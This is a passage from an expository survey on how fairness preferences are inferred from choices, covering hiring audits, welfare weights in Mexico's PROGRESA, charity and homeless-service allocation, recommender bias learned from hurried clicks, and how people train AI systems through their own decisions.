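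The size of the gap depended on the job. For black men it was 5.1 points in management jobs, where a black man had to send about seven applications for every five that a white man sent. In office and administrative jobs it was 1.7 points. Braun and colleagues explain this by how much each job leaves to the evaluator's discretion. In their model, an employer's overall impression of an applicant is

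impression = *E* × subjective judgement + (1 − *E*) × checkable evidence

where *E* is the weight on judgement. They calculate it for each occupation as *E* = *B*/(*B* + *P*). *B* is higher when the work is analytical or involves managing people, which is hard to assess from a résumé, and *P* is higher when the work is routine and easy to test. If *B* is 1.8 and *P* is 1.2, for example, *E* is 0.6.

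The model assumes that employers judge minority applicants less accurately, not that they think them worse on average. Employers may pay them less attention or know less about their backgrounds. Less accurate judgment alone can keep someone from getting a callback. Suppose the average applicant scores 50, an employer calls anyone she expects to score at least 65, and two applicants both look like an 80. She trusts her impression of the white applicant more, so she moves her estimate of him 60 percent of the way from 50 to 80, which gives 68, and calls him. She moves her estimate of the black applicant only 40 percent of the way, which gives 62, and doesn't call. The extra inaccuracy in the overall impression grows with the square of *E*, so it is more than twice as large when *E* is 0.6 as when it is 0.4.

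The results for the randomly assigned credentials fit this account fairly well. In jobs with little discretion, white men led everyone else by about two points. An internship in sales and client work, or a combination of programming and data skills, reduced that lead by about four points, enough to close it, although the estimates are imprecise. In jobs with a lot of discretion, the same credentials did not reduce white men's lead.

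This evidence is weaker than the size of the audit suggests. Braun and colleagues could randomize credentials but not the kind of job, so jobs with more discretion may differ in other ways. When they corrected for having tested six credentials, only the result for the sales internship remained statistically significant. Study abroad raised callbacks but didn't narrow the gap in either kind of job. The broader pattern across occupations also depends heavily on a few common occupations and is not statistically significant in an analysis that accounts for this.

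The results also don't rule out taste, and Braun and colleagues don't claim otherwise. A prejudiced manager who has to follow a checklist can't easily reject someone who meets every item on it. But if the job calls for "leadership", she can always decide that an applicant lacks it. Credentials would then close the gap in routine jobs by constraining her choices, without changing her beliefs.

Kline and colleagues found some evidence of taste-based discrimination, which comes from prejudice. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1957 that prejudice costs firms money, and the racial gap was smaller at more profitable firms. But profitable firms may also have better-run personnel departments, which could explain the smaller gap. Gaps were much smaller at firms where callbacks came from a few central telephone numbers, which suggests that a firm's recruiting practices matter too. Two companies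 whose managers hold the same views could treat applicants differently because one lets each branch decide whom to call back.

Employers may also be responding to their customers. The gaps in Kline and colleagues' audit were larger in industries where staff deal with people a lot, including car dealers and some kinds of retail. Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern for jobs that combine discretion with a lot of contact with customers and co-workers, and it was strongest for white women. They say they can't separate customers' prejudice from employers' difficulty in judging people skills. A shop manager who expects customers to prefer white staff may give in to that preference even if she thinks it unfair. Her callbacks would then be better evidence of her customers' preferences than of her own idea of fairness.

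An audit can show discrimination by establishing that employers treat similar applicants unequally, but it can't show that they think unequal treatment is fair. The same manager might treat similar applicants very unequally in one job and equally in another, depending on whether the firm gave her a test to assess them with.

### Choosing a hiring algorithm

An employer who adopts a screening program makes some of these decisions in advance, by choosing what information the program will use. Estornell, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness* (2024), studied this choice from both sides. They told workers on Mechanical Turk that an algorithm would decide who was hired to label pictures of dogs by breed. Other participants, the *selectors*, each saw two of three possible algorithms and recommended one for use:

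| | Information used | Accuracy, small differences | Accuracy, large differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | Score on a labeling test | 88.4% | 73.0% |
| Algorithm 2 | Test score, eyesight and age | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| Algorithm 3 | All of these, plus parents' occupation and income | 94.7% | 94.7% |

People don't choose their eyesight, age or parents' income. Most people can see why eyesight and age might matter for this task, but parents' income isn't obviously relevant. None of the algorithms existed. The researchers hired workers at random and explained the deception afterwards.

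The 114 selectors strongly preferred the more accurate algorithm in each pair, even if it used parents' income. They mostly thought it was fairer as well. In surveys, too, many people treat accuracy as part of fairness. But while the selectors clearly recommended Algorithm 2 over Algorithm 1, they were too divided on which was fairer for the difference to be statistically significant. When fairness and accuracy conflicted, they tended to recommend the more accurate algorithm. Reminding them that fairness was important made no significant difference.

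The 1,404 workers answered questions about fairness and then chose whether to share a $1 bonus with the selector who had supposedly picked the algorithm. Hired workers rated the process as fairer than rejected workers did, as Wang and colleagues had found with their "Master" qualification. However, the two groups were about equally likely to share the bonus.

Rejected workers who had not seen the accuracy figures rated all three algorithms about the same, but significantly fewer of them shared the bonus if they believed Algorithm 3 had rejected them. They seem to have disliked being judged on their parents' income, but to have shown it only when deciding whether to share money. Rejected workers who saw the accuracy figures were more accepting of Algorithm 3. When the differences in accuracy were large, they were most likely to share after a rejection by Algorithm 2 and least likely after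 one by Algorithm 1.

Sharing a bonus is an indirect measure of what someone thinks is fair, since a worker may keep the dollar because she needs it. A dollar is also worth far less than a job, and Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that people might react differently if more were at stake. The comparisons among rejected workers cover only part of the sample, and some of the differences are barely significant.

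A personal disadvantage sometimes affected workers' ratings more than rejection did. Workers with poor eyesight rated the process about one point lower on a five-point scale than other workers did, a bigger difference than the one between hired and rejected workers. Age and parents' income had no such effect, perhaps because few people could guess how the algorithm would use them.

Selectors apparently took higher accuracy as proof that information was relevant, while rejected workers also wanted to understand why the information was relevant. A company that let its managers choose the program would probably end up with Algorithm 3. If it then surveyed rejected workers but didn't tell them how accurate the program was, it would see no sign in their ratings that they minded.

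## Public programmes and scarce goods: values inferred from who is served

A government that gives one group of households priority for aid may care more about them, or may expect the aid to do them more good. Similarly, an employer who calls back fewer black applicants may dislike them, or may expect them to be less productive. But officials usually gain nothing by choosing one household over another, which makes them more like impartial spectators than employers are. Their decisions could therefore be a better guide to what they think is fair, if an observer also knows how much each household stood to gain.

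### From a ranking to a set of weights

A *welfare weight* is how much a decision rule counts a given benefit to one person relative to the same benefit to another. Suppose a programme ranks two households equally, although its aid is worth 10 units to the first and 8 to the second. If the ranking depends on weight multiplied by gain, then

first weight × 10 = second weight × 8

so the first household has 0.8 times the weight of the second. The ranking looks even-handed, but with equal weights the household that gains 10 would have come first.

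Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, extended this reasoning to thousands of households and several kinds of benefit. In their model, the value of helping a household is

value = *w* × (*b*₁ × first gain + *b*₂ × second gain + … + *a*)

Here *w* is the household's welfare weight, which can depend on traits such as income. Each *b* is the importance of one outcome, such as health, and *a* is the value of giving the household aid regardless of those outcomes.

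The researchers first estimate each household's gains, ideally from an experiment, and then find the *w*, *b* and *a* that make the actual ranking most likely. No real ranking fits such a formula exactly, so they add a random error to each household's value, which gives an ordinal logit model. The chance that a household comes first is *e* raised to the power of its value, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the households. The researchers then remove that household, calculate the chance that the next one comes first among those left, and so on down the list. The product of these chances is the probability of the whole ranking.

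Suppose a programme ranks households A, B and C in that order. Under one set of weights, helping A is worth 2, helping B is worth 1 and helping C is worth 0. A then has a 67 percent chance of coming first and B has a 73 percent chance of beating C, so the observed order has a 49 percent chance. Under another set, helping each household is worth the same and every order has a 17 percent chance, so the first set explains the ranking better.

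The method also requires some traits that change how much a household benefits but would not affect the weight officials give it. If every trait could affect both, the weights alone could explain any ranking. In the main example, these traits are details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34.

### What Mexico's ranking implied

PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997, paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, on condition that they kept up with doctor's visits or school attendance. The government ranked households by a poverty score based on traits such as income, occupation, housing and indigenous language. It also chose at random which 320 of 506 villages would join in 1998, while the other 186 waited until 2000.

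Björkegren and colleagues compared the two sets of villages to estimate how the money affected different households. On average it raised consumption by about 16 percent and slightly reduced young children's sick days, but it had little effect on school absences. Indigenous households gained much more than others, especially in consumption.

PROGRESA's ranking favored indigenous households, giving them about 1.8 times the priority of otherwise similar ones. But indigenous households also gained more from the program, and once the researchers accounted for this, the implied weight on them was about 16 percent lower than on others, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 20 percent lower. (The paper's figure is 17.4 percent because it treats a logarithm of −0.174 as a percentage.) If the government had weighted every household equally, it would have ranked indigenous households even higher.

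The negative sign is less certain than that interval suggests. The weight on indigenous households was positive when the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, and also when they used only whether each household was eligible instead of its place in the ranking. In both cases, the weight was still smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would imply. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of either favoritism toward indigenous households or bias against them.

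In 2023 the researchers surveyed 429 residents of Mexico to see whether they would have chosen similar weights. They used price lists, in which a respondent makes a series of choices while one amount changes step by step, and the point where she switches shows when she finds two options equally good. The researchers also calculated the weights implied by a revised poverty score that the government introduced in 2003. Converted to percentages, the estimates are:

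| Change in a household's weight if... | 1999 score | 2003 score | Residents in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is indigenous | −16% | +6% | +7% |
| Its income is twice as high | −12% | −5% | −5% |
| It has one more member | +11% | +9% | +2% |
| Its head is ten years older | −15% | −1% | +4% |
| Its head finished middle school | −52% | −34% | −6% |

Björkegren and colleagues describe the residents' weights as similar to those implied by the 1999 score. The directions match for income, household size and education, but the magnitudes differ a lot. The 1999 score implies that a benefit to a household with an educated head counts about half as much as the same benefit to another household, while residents would barely distinguish between them. The residents' estimates for income and household size are also imprecise enough to be consistent with no effect. In a plain-language summary for VoxDev,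 *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), the researchers note the main mismatch, that residents favor indigenous households. The 2003 score is closer to the residents' answers in every row, though the survey took place twenty years later and can't show what Mexicans thought at the time.

The ranking also does not fit well with the government's stated aims. Policy documents emphasized the health and education of poor children, but the researchers estimate that less than 1 percent of the programme's value implied by the ranking came from health and schooling, about 45 percent from higher consumption, and 55 percent from simply making the payment.

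Officials may still have been sincere about children. Parents decide how to use the money, so for outcomes that families choose, *b* measures only how much more weight the policy gives the outcome than parents do. If officials cared about schooling as much as parents did, its *b* would be zero. The estimates for health and schooling are also imprecise. The positive result for consumption is clearer, and the researchers take it as a sign of paternalism, since it implies that officials wanted families to consume more than the families would have chosen. Residents were paternalistic too. They wanted consumption, schooling and children's health to get more weight than they expected parents to give them, and they put more weight on children's health than the programme did.

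### Asking the public for its weights

Governments can also ask people for welfare weights before designing a policy. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, did this with 2,068 British adults in August 2025. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The researchers then told them to treat helping someone move from 2 to 3 as worth 100 units, and asked how much each higher step was worth on a scale from 0 to 100. The median answers were:

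| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 (fixed) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

Layard and Oparina summarize the answers with a formula in which the weight on a person with life satisfaction *U* is proportional to *U* raised to the power −*α*. If *α* is 0, a one-point gain counts the same for everyone, and a higher *α* gives more priority to people who are worse off. Their median estimate is 0.48, so a gain for someone with a life satisfaction of 2 counts about twice as much as the same gain for someone at 8.

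A weight of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose one policy moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3 and another, at the same cost, moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second helps more people, but with the public's weights the first is worth 100,000 units and the second 75,000.

About 21 percent of respondents said the questions made no sense to them, and their answers imply an *α* of −0.10, or almost no concern for inequality. Among those who said the questions made complete sense, *α* was 0.61. Layard and Oparina conclude that 0.48 may be too low. But respondents with more education found the questions clearer, so counting only those who understood them would underrepresent people with little schooling.

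The scale may have pushed answers the other way. The step from 2 to 3 was fixed at 100, the maximum, so respondents could not say that helping a happier person mattered more. Layard and Oparina limit the problem by leaving the fixed step out when they estimate *α*, but their claim that the bottom step is worth twice the top one still depends on it. Among the steps that respondents valued themselves, the lowest was worth about 1.7 times the highest.

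The method of asking matters even more. Cooper and colleagues offered 300 British adults hypothetical gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100 units, a move from 8 to 10 is worth between 2 and about 13 by their results, depending on how they combine people's answers. Layard and Oparina's figure is above 50. Results for income also depend on the method. When researchers ask whether to take money from a richer person and give part of it to a poorer one, *α* is usually between 0.1 and 0.5, but when they ask people to choose between whole societies, it ranges from 1 to over 3. A government that wanted to use the public's weights would have to decide which method to rely on.

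The answers implied an *α* of 0.49 among respondents who reported giving money to charity and 0.36 among those who did not. Volunteers and non-volunteers did not differ significantly in *α*.

### A food charity's dispatchers and the rule they helped to write

PROGRESA's officials followed a written score, but staff in many organizations decide case by case, and their past decisions may be a poor guide to what they want. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports such a case at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and canteens to organizations such as shelters and food pantries. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation, sometimes more than 100 times a day. About 20 percent of the recipient organizations received 70 percent of the donations.

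Lee and colleagues attribute this record to dispatchers, who often chose whoever was convenient and tended to remember organizations that had received food recently. The charity itself wanted a more equal distribution, which was one reason it asked for an algorithm. An observer who treated the record as a revealed preference might instead conclude that the charity favored a small group of organizations.

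The researchers built the algorithm from the judgments of the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, the date of their last donation and other traits, and chose which should get the food. The researchers used these choices to train a simple model of each person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who finished the study, ten decided that the trained model represented them better, and five chose their own rule.

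When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and each ranking counts as a vote. With three recipients, for example, the first in a ranking gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. The recipient with the most points comes top of the list. Participants thought some groups should have more say than others. On average they gave 46 percent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organizations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. The algorithm recommends recipients, and a human dispatcher makes the final choice.

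Lee and colleagues then replayed 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 to see where the algorithm would have sent them.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate of the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

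A Gini index of 0 means every organization gets the same amount, and 100 means one gets everything. Choosing recipients at random gave 32. The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poor areas, and volunteers would not have had to drive further. If the dispatchers had been deliberately trading equality for shorter trips, it should have been hard for the algorithm to improve on both.

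The comparison is a simulation, and it may make the algorithm look better than it is. The researchers ruled out recipients that were closed or couldn't handle a type of food, but the dispatchers faced other constraints too. A nearby pantry might have had a full freezer that day, for example. The people who eat the food also had no vote, and almost all the participants were white.

Even the charity's staff had no single settled set of priorities for the algorithm to copy. When one employee wrote a scoring rule, she favored poor areas. When she judged pairs, she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She eventually chose the model trained on her pairs, saying that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Both versions were stated preferences, with no real food at stake, so a gap between ideals and practice can appear before anyone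 makes a real decision. People can also judge pairs inconsistently, as they do with kidney patients, and some participants said they had applied their own rules inconsistently at first.

### Caseworkers and homeless households

Caseworkers who help homeless people make similar decisions, with more at stake. In St. Louis, Missouri, they mainly chose between emergency shelter and transitional housing. Transitional housing is scarcer and more intensive, and it generally does more to keep people from becoming homeless again. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) examines the city's records from 2007 to 2014, when caseworkers had no formula to follow and had to balance helping the most vulnerable against helping those who would benefit most.

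The researchers tried to infer the caseworkers' rules by training two types of model to predict which households received which services. The simpler type was a short decision tree, a list of at most four yes-or-no questions. One tree assigned transitional housing to households headed by men who earned no more than about $667 a month and who either had called the hotline before or were under 23. The other type could combine many more details. The researchers scored each model by the chance that it would rank a household that received a service above one that did not. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

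| | Short tree | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shelter | 76% | 95% |
| Transitional housing | 87% | 94% |

Caseworkers were therefore highly consistent, and simple rules accounted for much of what they did. Pokharel and colleagues treat the decisions that the short trees predicted incorrectly as the caseworkers' use of discretion. These exceptions mostly involved less vulnerable households. When caseworkers moved a household up from a shelter to transitional housing, it stood to benefit more than a randomly chosen household would have. Households moved down to a shelter did not lose significantly more than randomly chosen ones would have.

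This suggests that caseworkers gave priority to need in ordinary cases and made exceptions where the better housing would do the most good. But the researchers estimated the benefits with another model, and counted only whether a household returned to homeless services. They also did not calculate welfare weights. Caseworkers' decisions can also be predictable without reflecting their preferences. If the only free beds were in a hostel for young men, the rule about men under 23 would reflect the available housing more than the caseworkers' values.

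Researchers can also ask about these decisions directly. USC Center for AI in Society's *Preference Elicitation for Decision Making Assistance in Social Work-Related Interventions* describes a system for officials who allocate housing in Los Angeles. The system asks them to compare pairs of options and uses each answer to choose the next question, so that a short interview can identify their priorities. According to *Street-Level AI* (2025), Kube and colleagues used St. Louis's records to create ten hypothetical pairs of households and had people decide which services to give them. People answering such questions can choose transitional housing even when none would be available in practice.

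### Capacity, mistakes and aims that nobody measured

A shortage of beds can change a caseworker's decisions even if her values stay the same. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who normally follows a rule but can override it a limited number of times. Suppose she has one override left and two days to go. Tomorrow there is a 50 percent chance of a case in which an override would do 10 units of good on average, so saving the override is worth 5. She should not use it today for a household that would gain 4. If the same household arrived tomorrow, she should use it, because there would be no later cases to save it for. An observer who saw only the first decision might think that she put a low weight on that household.

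The St. Louis records are consistent with this. Caseworkers made more exceptions in favor of a type of housing when people had recently moved out of it, and fewer when it was crowded. They also made more exceptions on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. Pokharel and colleagues caution that staffing and intake schedules could explain the timing.

Scarcity can also make a mild preference look extreme. Suppose 100 families and 100 single men need housing, and an agency serves families first. With 200 places, everyone gets one. With 150, all the families and half the men get one, and with 100, only the families do. The rule never changes, but the gap between the two groups grows from zero to 100 percentage points. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) argues that any priority rule will create a worse-off group when places are scarce enough. It cites Passaro, who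 found that single men had the lowest priority for housing support in North America. Passaro attributed this partly to ideas about who deserves help, but also called it an unintended result of trying to protect women and children.

A complete ranking like PROGRESA's avoids this problem because the order of households doesn't depend on how many the budget will cover, but inferences from it can still be wrong. Officials in 1999 may not have known how much more indigenous households would gain. If they thought everyone would gain the same, they may have ranked indigenous households higher because they *did* favor them, and the low implied weight would reflect a wrong forecast. Björkegren and colleagues accept that mistaken beliefs can make the implied weights differ from the officials' own, and suggest that officials who see the results could correct the policy.

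Leaving out something officials cared about causes a different kind of error. The PROGRESA analysis covers consumption, children's health and school attendance, and assumes that any other effect of the money was either zero or of no value to the government. If officials also wanted families to invest in livestock or tools, and some groups invested more, the method would give those groups a higher welfare weight. Similarly, if a programme favors one race and the analyst leaves race out, the estimates may show a preference for the income level most common in that race. Choosing which traits and outcomes to include is partly a judgment about what officials could have cared about, which researchers can't make from the allocation alone.

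## AI systems trained on human choices

Researchers who estimate welfare weights try to work out what officials valued, but most AI systems that learn from people's choices skip this step. A video site's recommender, for example, uses patterns in users' past clicks to predict how likely each user is to click on each new video, then lists the most likely ones first. Click records don't show why anyone clicked, so the system copies habits and reflexes along with values.

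A hiring program trained on the Milwaukee employers' callbacks would have the same problem. It would give black applicants lower scores whether the employers had disliked them, underestimated them or unknowingly held them to a different standard. The data would not include the employers' answers about Chad, which did not depend on his race.

### What clicks can reveal

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, describe the problem with a short formula. It builds on psychological research in which people show more prejudice in snap decisions than in slow ones:

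chance of a click = *L*(*u* × (1 − *b* × *g*))

Here *u* is the post's utility, or how much the user would value it. *g* is 1 if the person who posted it belongs to a different group from the user, and 0 otherwise. *b* is the user's bias against other groups, which is larger when she chooses quickly. *L* is the logistic function, *L*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*), which turns any number into a probability.

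Suppose a post has a utility of 2, and the user's bias against other groups is 0.1 when she takes her time and 0.4 when she hurries. If someone from her own group posted it, she has an 88 percent chance of clicking. If someone from another group did, the chance is 86 percent when she takes her time and 77 percent when she hurries.

A system given only the 77 percent can't recover her values from it. A utility of 2 with a bias of 0.4 gives *L*(1.2), but so does a utility of 1.2 with no bias. More clicks of the same kind would only make the 77 percent more precise. Adding her unhurried clicks gives a second equation, but there are now three unknowns, the utility and the two biases. If an analyst assumed that she has no bias when she takes her time, they would estimate the utility at 1.8 and the hurried bias at 0.33, which are both too low. Comparing her clicks on the two groups' posts works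 only if she would value the posts equally, and whether she would is part of what the analyst wants to find out.

The formula is better as a sketch than as a literal description. A click rate below 50 percent requires a negative utility, and when bias shrinks a negative utility toward zero, the click rate rises. Taken literally, the formula implies that bias increases clicks on other groups' posts when people click on them less than half the time, as they usually do. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the utility would avoid this problem and keep the main idea.

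Ranking can also enlarge a bias. Suppose users choose 19 percent of films recommended by someone from their own group and 18 percent of the others. The popularity of individual films varies much more than this, so a list ordered by actual popularity would mix the two groups of films. But a program that predicts clicks only from the group of the person recommending each film would put every own-group film above all the others. Real systems use more information, but they still average over whatever they don't measure, so the difference between groups accounts for more of the variation in their predictions than in the films' actual popularity. They also pool data from many users, so a user with no bias can get a ranking that reflects other users' bias.

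### Choosing films in a hurry

Agan and colleagues tested these ideas by asking people to choose four films from a series of recommendations, promising them a link to watch one of the four. The reviews were real, but the researchers randomly assigned them invented names that suggested the recommender's race and gender, as in a hiring audit.

Some participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. Others had five minutes, were told this was not much, and watched a clock counting down in milliseconds. The researchers then trained one ranking program on the unhurried choices and another on the rushed ones, and compared how the two ranked films for people whose choices they had left out of the training data.

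The first experiment had 981 participants, roughly representative of Americans by race, and the second had 753 white men. "Own group" meant the same race or gender.

| | Own-group lead in people's choices | Own-group lead in the program's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, unhurried | 1.4 points | about 1 place |
| First experiment, rushed | 3.1 points | 2.7 places |
| Second experiment, unhurried | 0.8 points (not significant) | 1.9 places |
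| Second experiment, rushed | 0.5 points (not significant) | 3.3 places |

The first experiment fits the theory well. People chose about 18 percent of the films that other groups recommended, so a lead of 3.1 points is substantial. The evidence of bias among unhurried participants is weak, because the paper's regression table puts their lead at 0.9 points instead of 1.4, and that lead is not statistically significant. The increase under time pressure is significant.

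The second experiment is harder to interpret. Rushed participants favored their own group no more than unhurried ones did, yet the program trained on their choices was more biased. Agan and colleagues explain that averaging removes much of the random variation in individual choices, so a bias too small to detect in the choices can be clear in the ranking. This is true, but averaging can also make a chance difference clear. If the men in the training sample happened to choose a few more films with white or male names, the program would learn to favor such films. The experiment therefore shows that a ranking can be biased even when its training data pass a test for bias, but it does not confirm that hurrying makes people more biased.

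A third experiment tested how such a ranking affects later choices. The researchers gave a new sample of white men five minutes to choose from films listed either in random order or in the order produced by the program trained on the second experiment's rushed choices. The program ranked own-group films about eight places higher than the others. People favored their own group by 0.8 points when the order was random, which again was not significant, and by 4.3 points when the program set the order. People tend to start at the top of a list, where the program had put mostly own-group films. If a company retrained the program on these new choices, the company would see what looked like a strong preference for one's own group, most of which the program had produced.

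Agan (2025) has since registered larger versions of the experiment, also under the title *Automating Automaticity*. The researchers did not know how fast people had to choose before they began to act automatically, so they planned one test with the same five-minute limit and another with a one-minute limit, each with 1,600 white men. Each test could detect an effect of time pressure of about 2.1 points, the size found in the first experiment. The experiments were scheduled for July 2025, but the registration lists no results, so the evidence on whether hurrying changes people's choices is still one significant result and one null result.

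### Facebook's feed and its friend suggestions

Agan and colleagues also looked for the pattern on Facebook by comparing News Feed, which ranks posts, with People You May Know, which ranks suggested friends. In a survey of 300 people, users said they gave more thought to adding a friend than to interacting with a post, so the theory predicts more bias in News Feed.

The researchers interviewed 662 American users by video and had them share their screens. Each user rated the personal posts among the first 60 items in the feed, from 1 for "can skip" to 7 for posts they definitely wanted to see. The interviewers recorded each post's position and the apparent race of the person who posted it.

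Users wanted to see posts by people of their own race and of other races about equally. But among posts that a user rated the same, those by people of her own race ranked 1.19 places higher on average. That is about 70 percent of the 1.69 places that a post moved up when she wanted to see it more by one standard deviation of her ratings.

For 436 of the users, the researchers also recorded 60 friend suggestions and detected no racial bias in them. The estimate slightly favored other races, and its margin of error excluded an own-race advantage of more than about 0.2 places. A smaller audit of 200 Hindu and Muslim users in India gave similar results. Posts from the user's own religion ranked 1.11 places higher in the feed than equally rated posts from the other religion. The difference for friend suggestions was about 0.2 places, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference of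 0.8.

The two rankings are hard to compare directly, because users rated posts by how much they wanted to see them but rated suggested friends by how familiar they were. Someone may know a former classmate well without wanting to befriend him. So the audit shows that the feed departed from users' stated wishes, but for friend suggestions it shows only that race made no difference among equally familiar people. The two systems may also differ in ways unrelated to how quickly people choose, and the researchers could not inspect Facebook's code.

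Users may have overstated their interest in posts by people of other races to look good. The researchers asked users for their own race but did not tell them that the study was about racial bias, and none of the 50 users they asked about its purpose guessed it. They also argue that a wish to look good should have distorted the answers about friend suggestions. That argument is weaker, since people have less reason to misstate whether they recognize someone. Users' closeness to the people posting is another possible explanation. The feed still favored the user's own race when the researchers separated out posts by relatives, but close friends could have a similar effect.

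Many companies combine quick and slow behavior in a single score. Agan and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that TikTok ranked videos by a weighted average of predicted likes, comments and playing time. The reported formula did not account for the fact that writing a comment takes some thought, while letting a video run takes none.

### People who know they are teaching a machine

People scrolling through a feed probably aren't thinking about what the system will learn from them, and they might choose differently if they were. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people respond to offers in the ultimatum game, where rejecting an offer leaves both sides with nothing. They told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make offers. Across five experiments, these participants rejected unfair offers more often,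 even though it cost them money. Each experiment had about 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024).

A selfish player might give up $2 now so that the AI will offer her more later. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this explanation by telling some participants that they would never encounter the AI they were training. These participants also gave up money to make the AI fairer, so hope of a better offer can't be the whole explanation.

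The effect makes training data a poor guide to how people normally behave. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder who accepts $3 out of $10 has an *α*, the weight she puts on getting less than the other player, of at most 0.75. If she rejects the same offer because she is training an AI, the formula puts her *α* above 0.75. Both choices involve real money, but no single *α* fits them. A company that trained a bargaining program on her rejections would overestimate how often people turn down such offers in ordinary life.

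It is debatable whether her rejection is a choice or a kind of statement. She gives up money to make it, so it meets the usual definition of a revealed preference. But she is also telling the AI's developers how she thinks the AI should behave, much as she might in a survey. On one interpretation, her choice now decides what she and the other player earn in this round and also affects how the AI will treat people later. She has a stake in the earnings, but if she will never meet the AI, she is an impartial spectator of how it treats people. Her rejection can then reveal a real preference about how AI systems should divide money while misrepresenting what she would accept for herself.

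But that interpretation doesn't explain why participants who had trained an AI kept rejecting more unfair offers when they came back to play again and learned that their choices would no longer train anything. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behavior had become a habit. Some participants may instead have changed their minds about which offers they should accept. Either way, a developer can't recover people's original behavior just by telling them that the training is over.

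The reason for the initial change is also unclear. Kool, quoted by WashU, suggests that participants may not have thought about the AI's future at all, and that the training task may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) investigated this in three further experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* This time, participants trained an AI to *respond* to offers that they or other people would make in a later session. A participant whose own offers would go to the AI could earn more by accepting every offer, both in the current round and in the later session, because the AI would learn to accept anything. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers infer that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

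The result is good evidence that participants weren't carefully maximizing their earnings, but weaker evidence that they weren't thinking, because someone who has thought hard and wants AI systems to refuse unfair offers would also reject those offers.

If these rejections were intuitive, the lesson from the film experiments may not apply to all fast decisions. People showed more favoritism when they chose films quickly, but they enforced a norm of equal sharing when they responded quickly to offers. A developer who gave less weight to every fast decision would reduce the influence of prejudice in the first case and of people's sense of fairness in the second.

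People could also teach a system to be less fair. Treiman told WashU that although the participants seemed to want a fairer AI, other people might have different agendas. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) notes more generally that people often adapt their behavior to how they think a system works. For example, a user who thinks a feed tracks her clicks might avoid posts she would enjoy because she doesn't want to see more of them.

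### Whose judgments the annotators supply

Developers often train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People known as annotators compare possible outputs, and developers train a second model to predict which outputs they prefer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the second model. An annotator usually has no personal stake in the choice, so her answers are mostly stated preferences, even though they may affect how the language model treats other people.

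In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) studied how such judgments vary with the annotator. They recruited 1,000 people online and showed each person 20 pairs of social media comments, many of them offensive. The comments in a pair said much the same thing about different groups, such as two religions. Annotators said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other, and then guessed what the average American would answer. The researchers chose these pairs because people had disagreed about them in earlier work.

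Annotators' own answers varied with their age, politics and education. Compared with university graduates, people whose education ended with high school had 0.79 times the odds of accepting that a moderator could treat the two comments differently. If 30 percent of graduates accepted this, about 25 percent of the high-school group would. Political independents were more likely than Democrats to want the comments treated alike, and Republicans did not differ significantly from Democrats. The direction of the age difference is uncertain because the paper's table implies that people aged 38 and over were more likely to want equal treatment, while its text states that younger people were.

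White and non-white annotators did not differ significantly in their own answers, nor did LGBTQ+ annotators and others. But they differed in their guesses about the average American. LGBTQ+ annotators had 1.25 times the odds of guessing that the average American would accept different treatment. Their guesses matched their own opinions 73 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for people over 67.

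The researchers trained their models on annotators' guesses about what other people think. They needed older data to get models that clearly beat chance, and most of that data contained only guesses. If annotators underestimate how much Americans care about equal treatment, the models will too, even if every annotator personally favors it.

Models trained on answers from annotators of different races or age groups performed differently on a common test, but training on a group's answers did not reliably produce the best predictions for that group. For example, the model trained on white annotators' answers predicted non-white annotators' answers slightly better than the model trained on non-white annotators' answers did. All the models were fairly weak, typically scoring around 60 percent where guessing would score 50.

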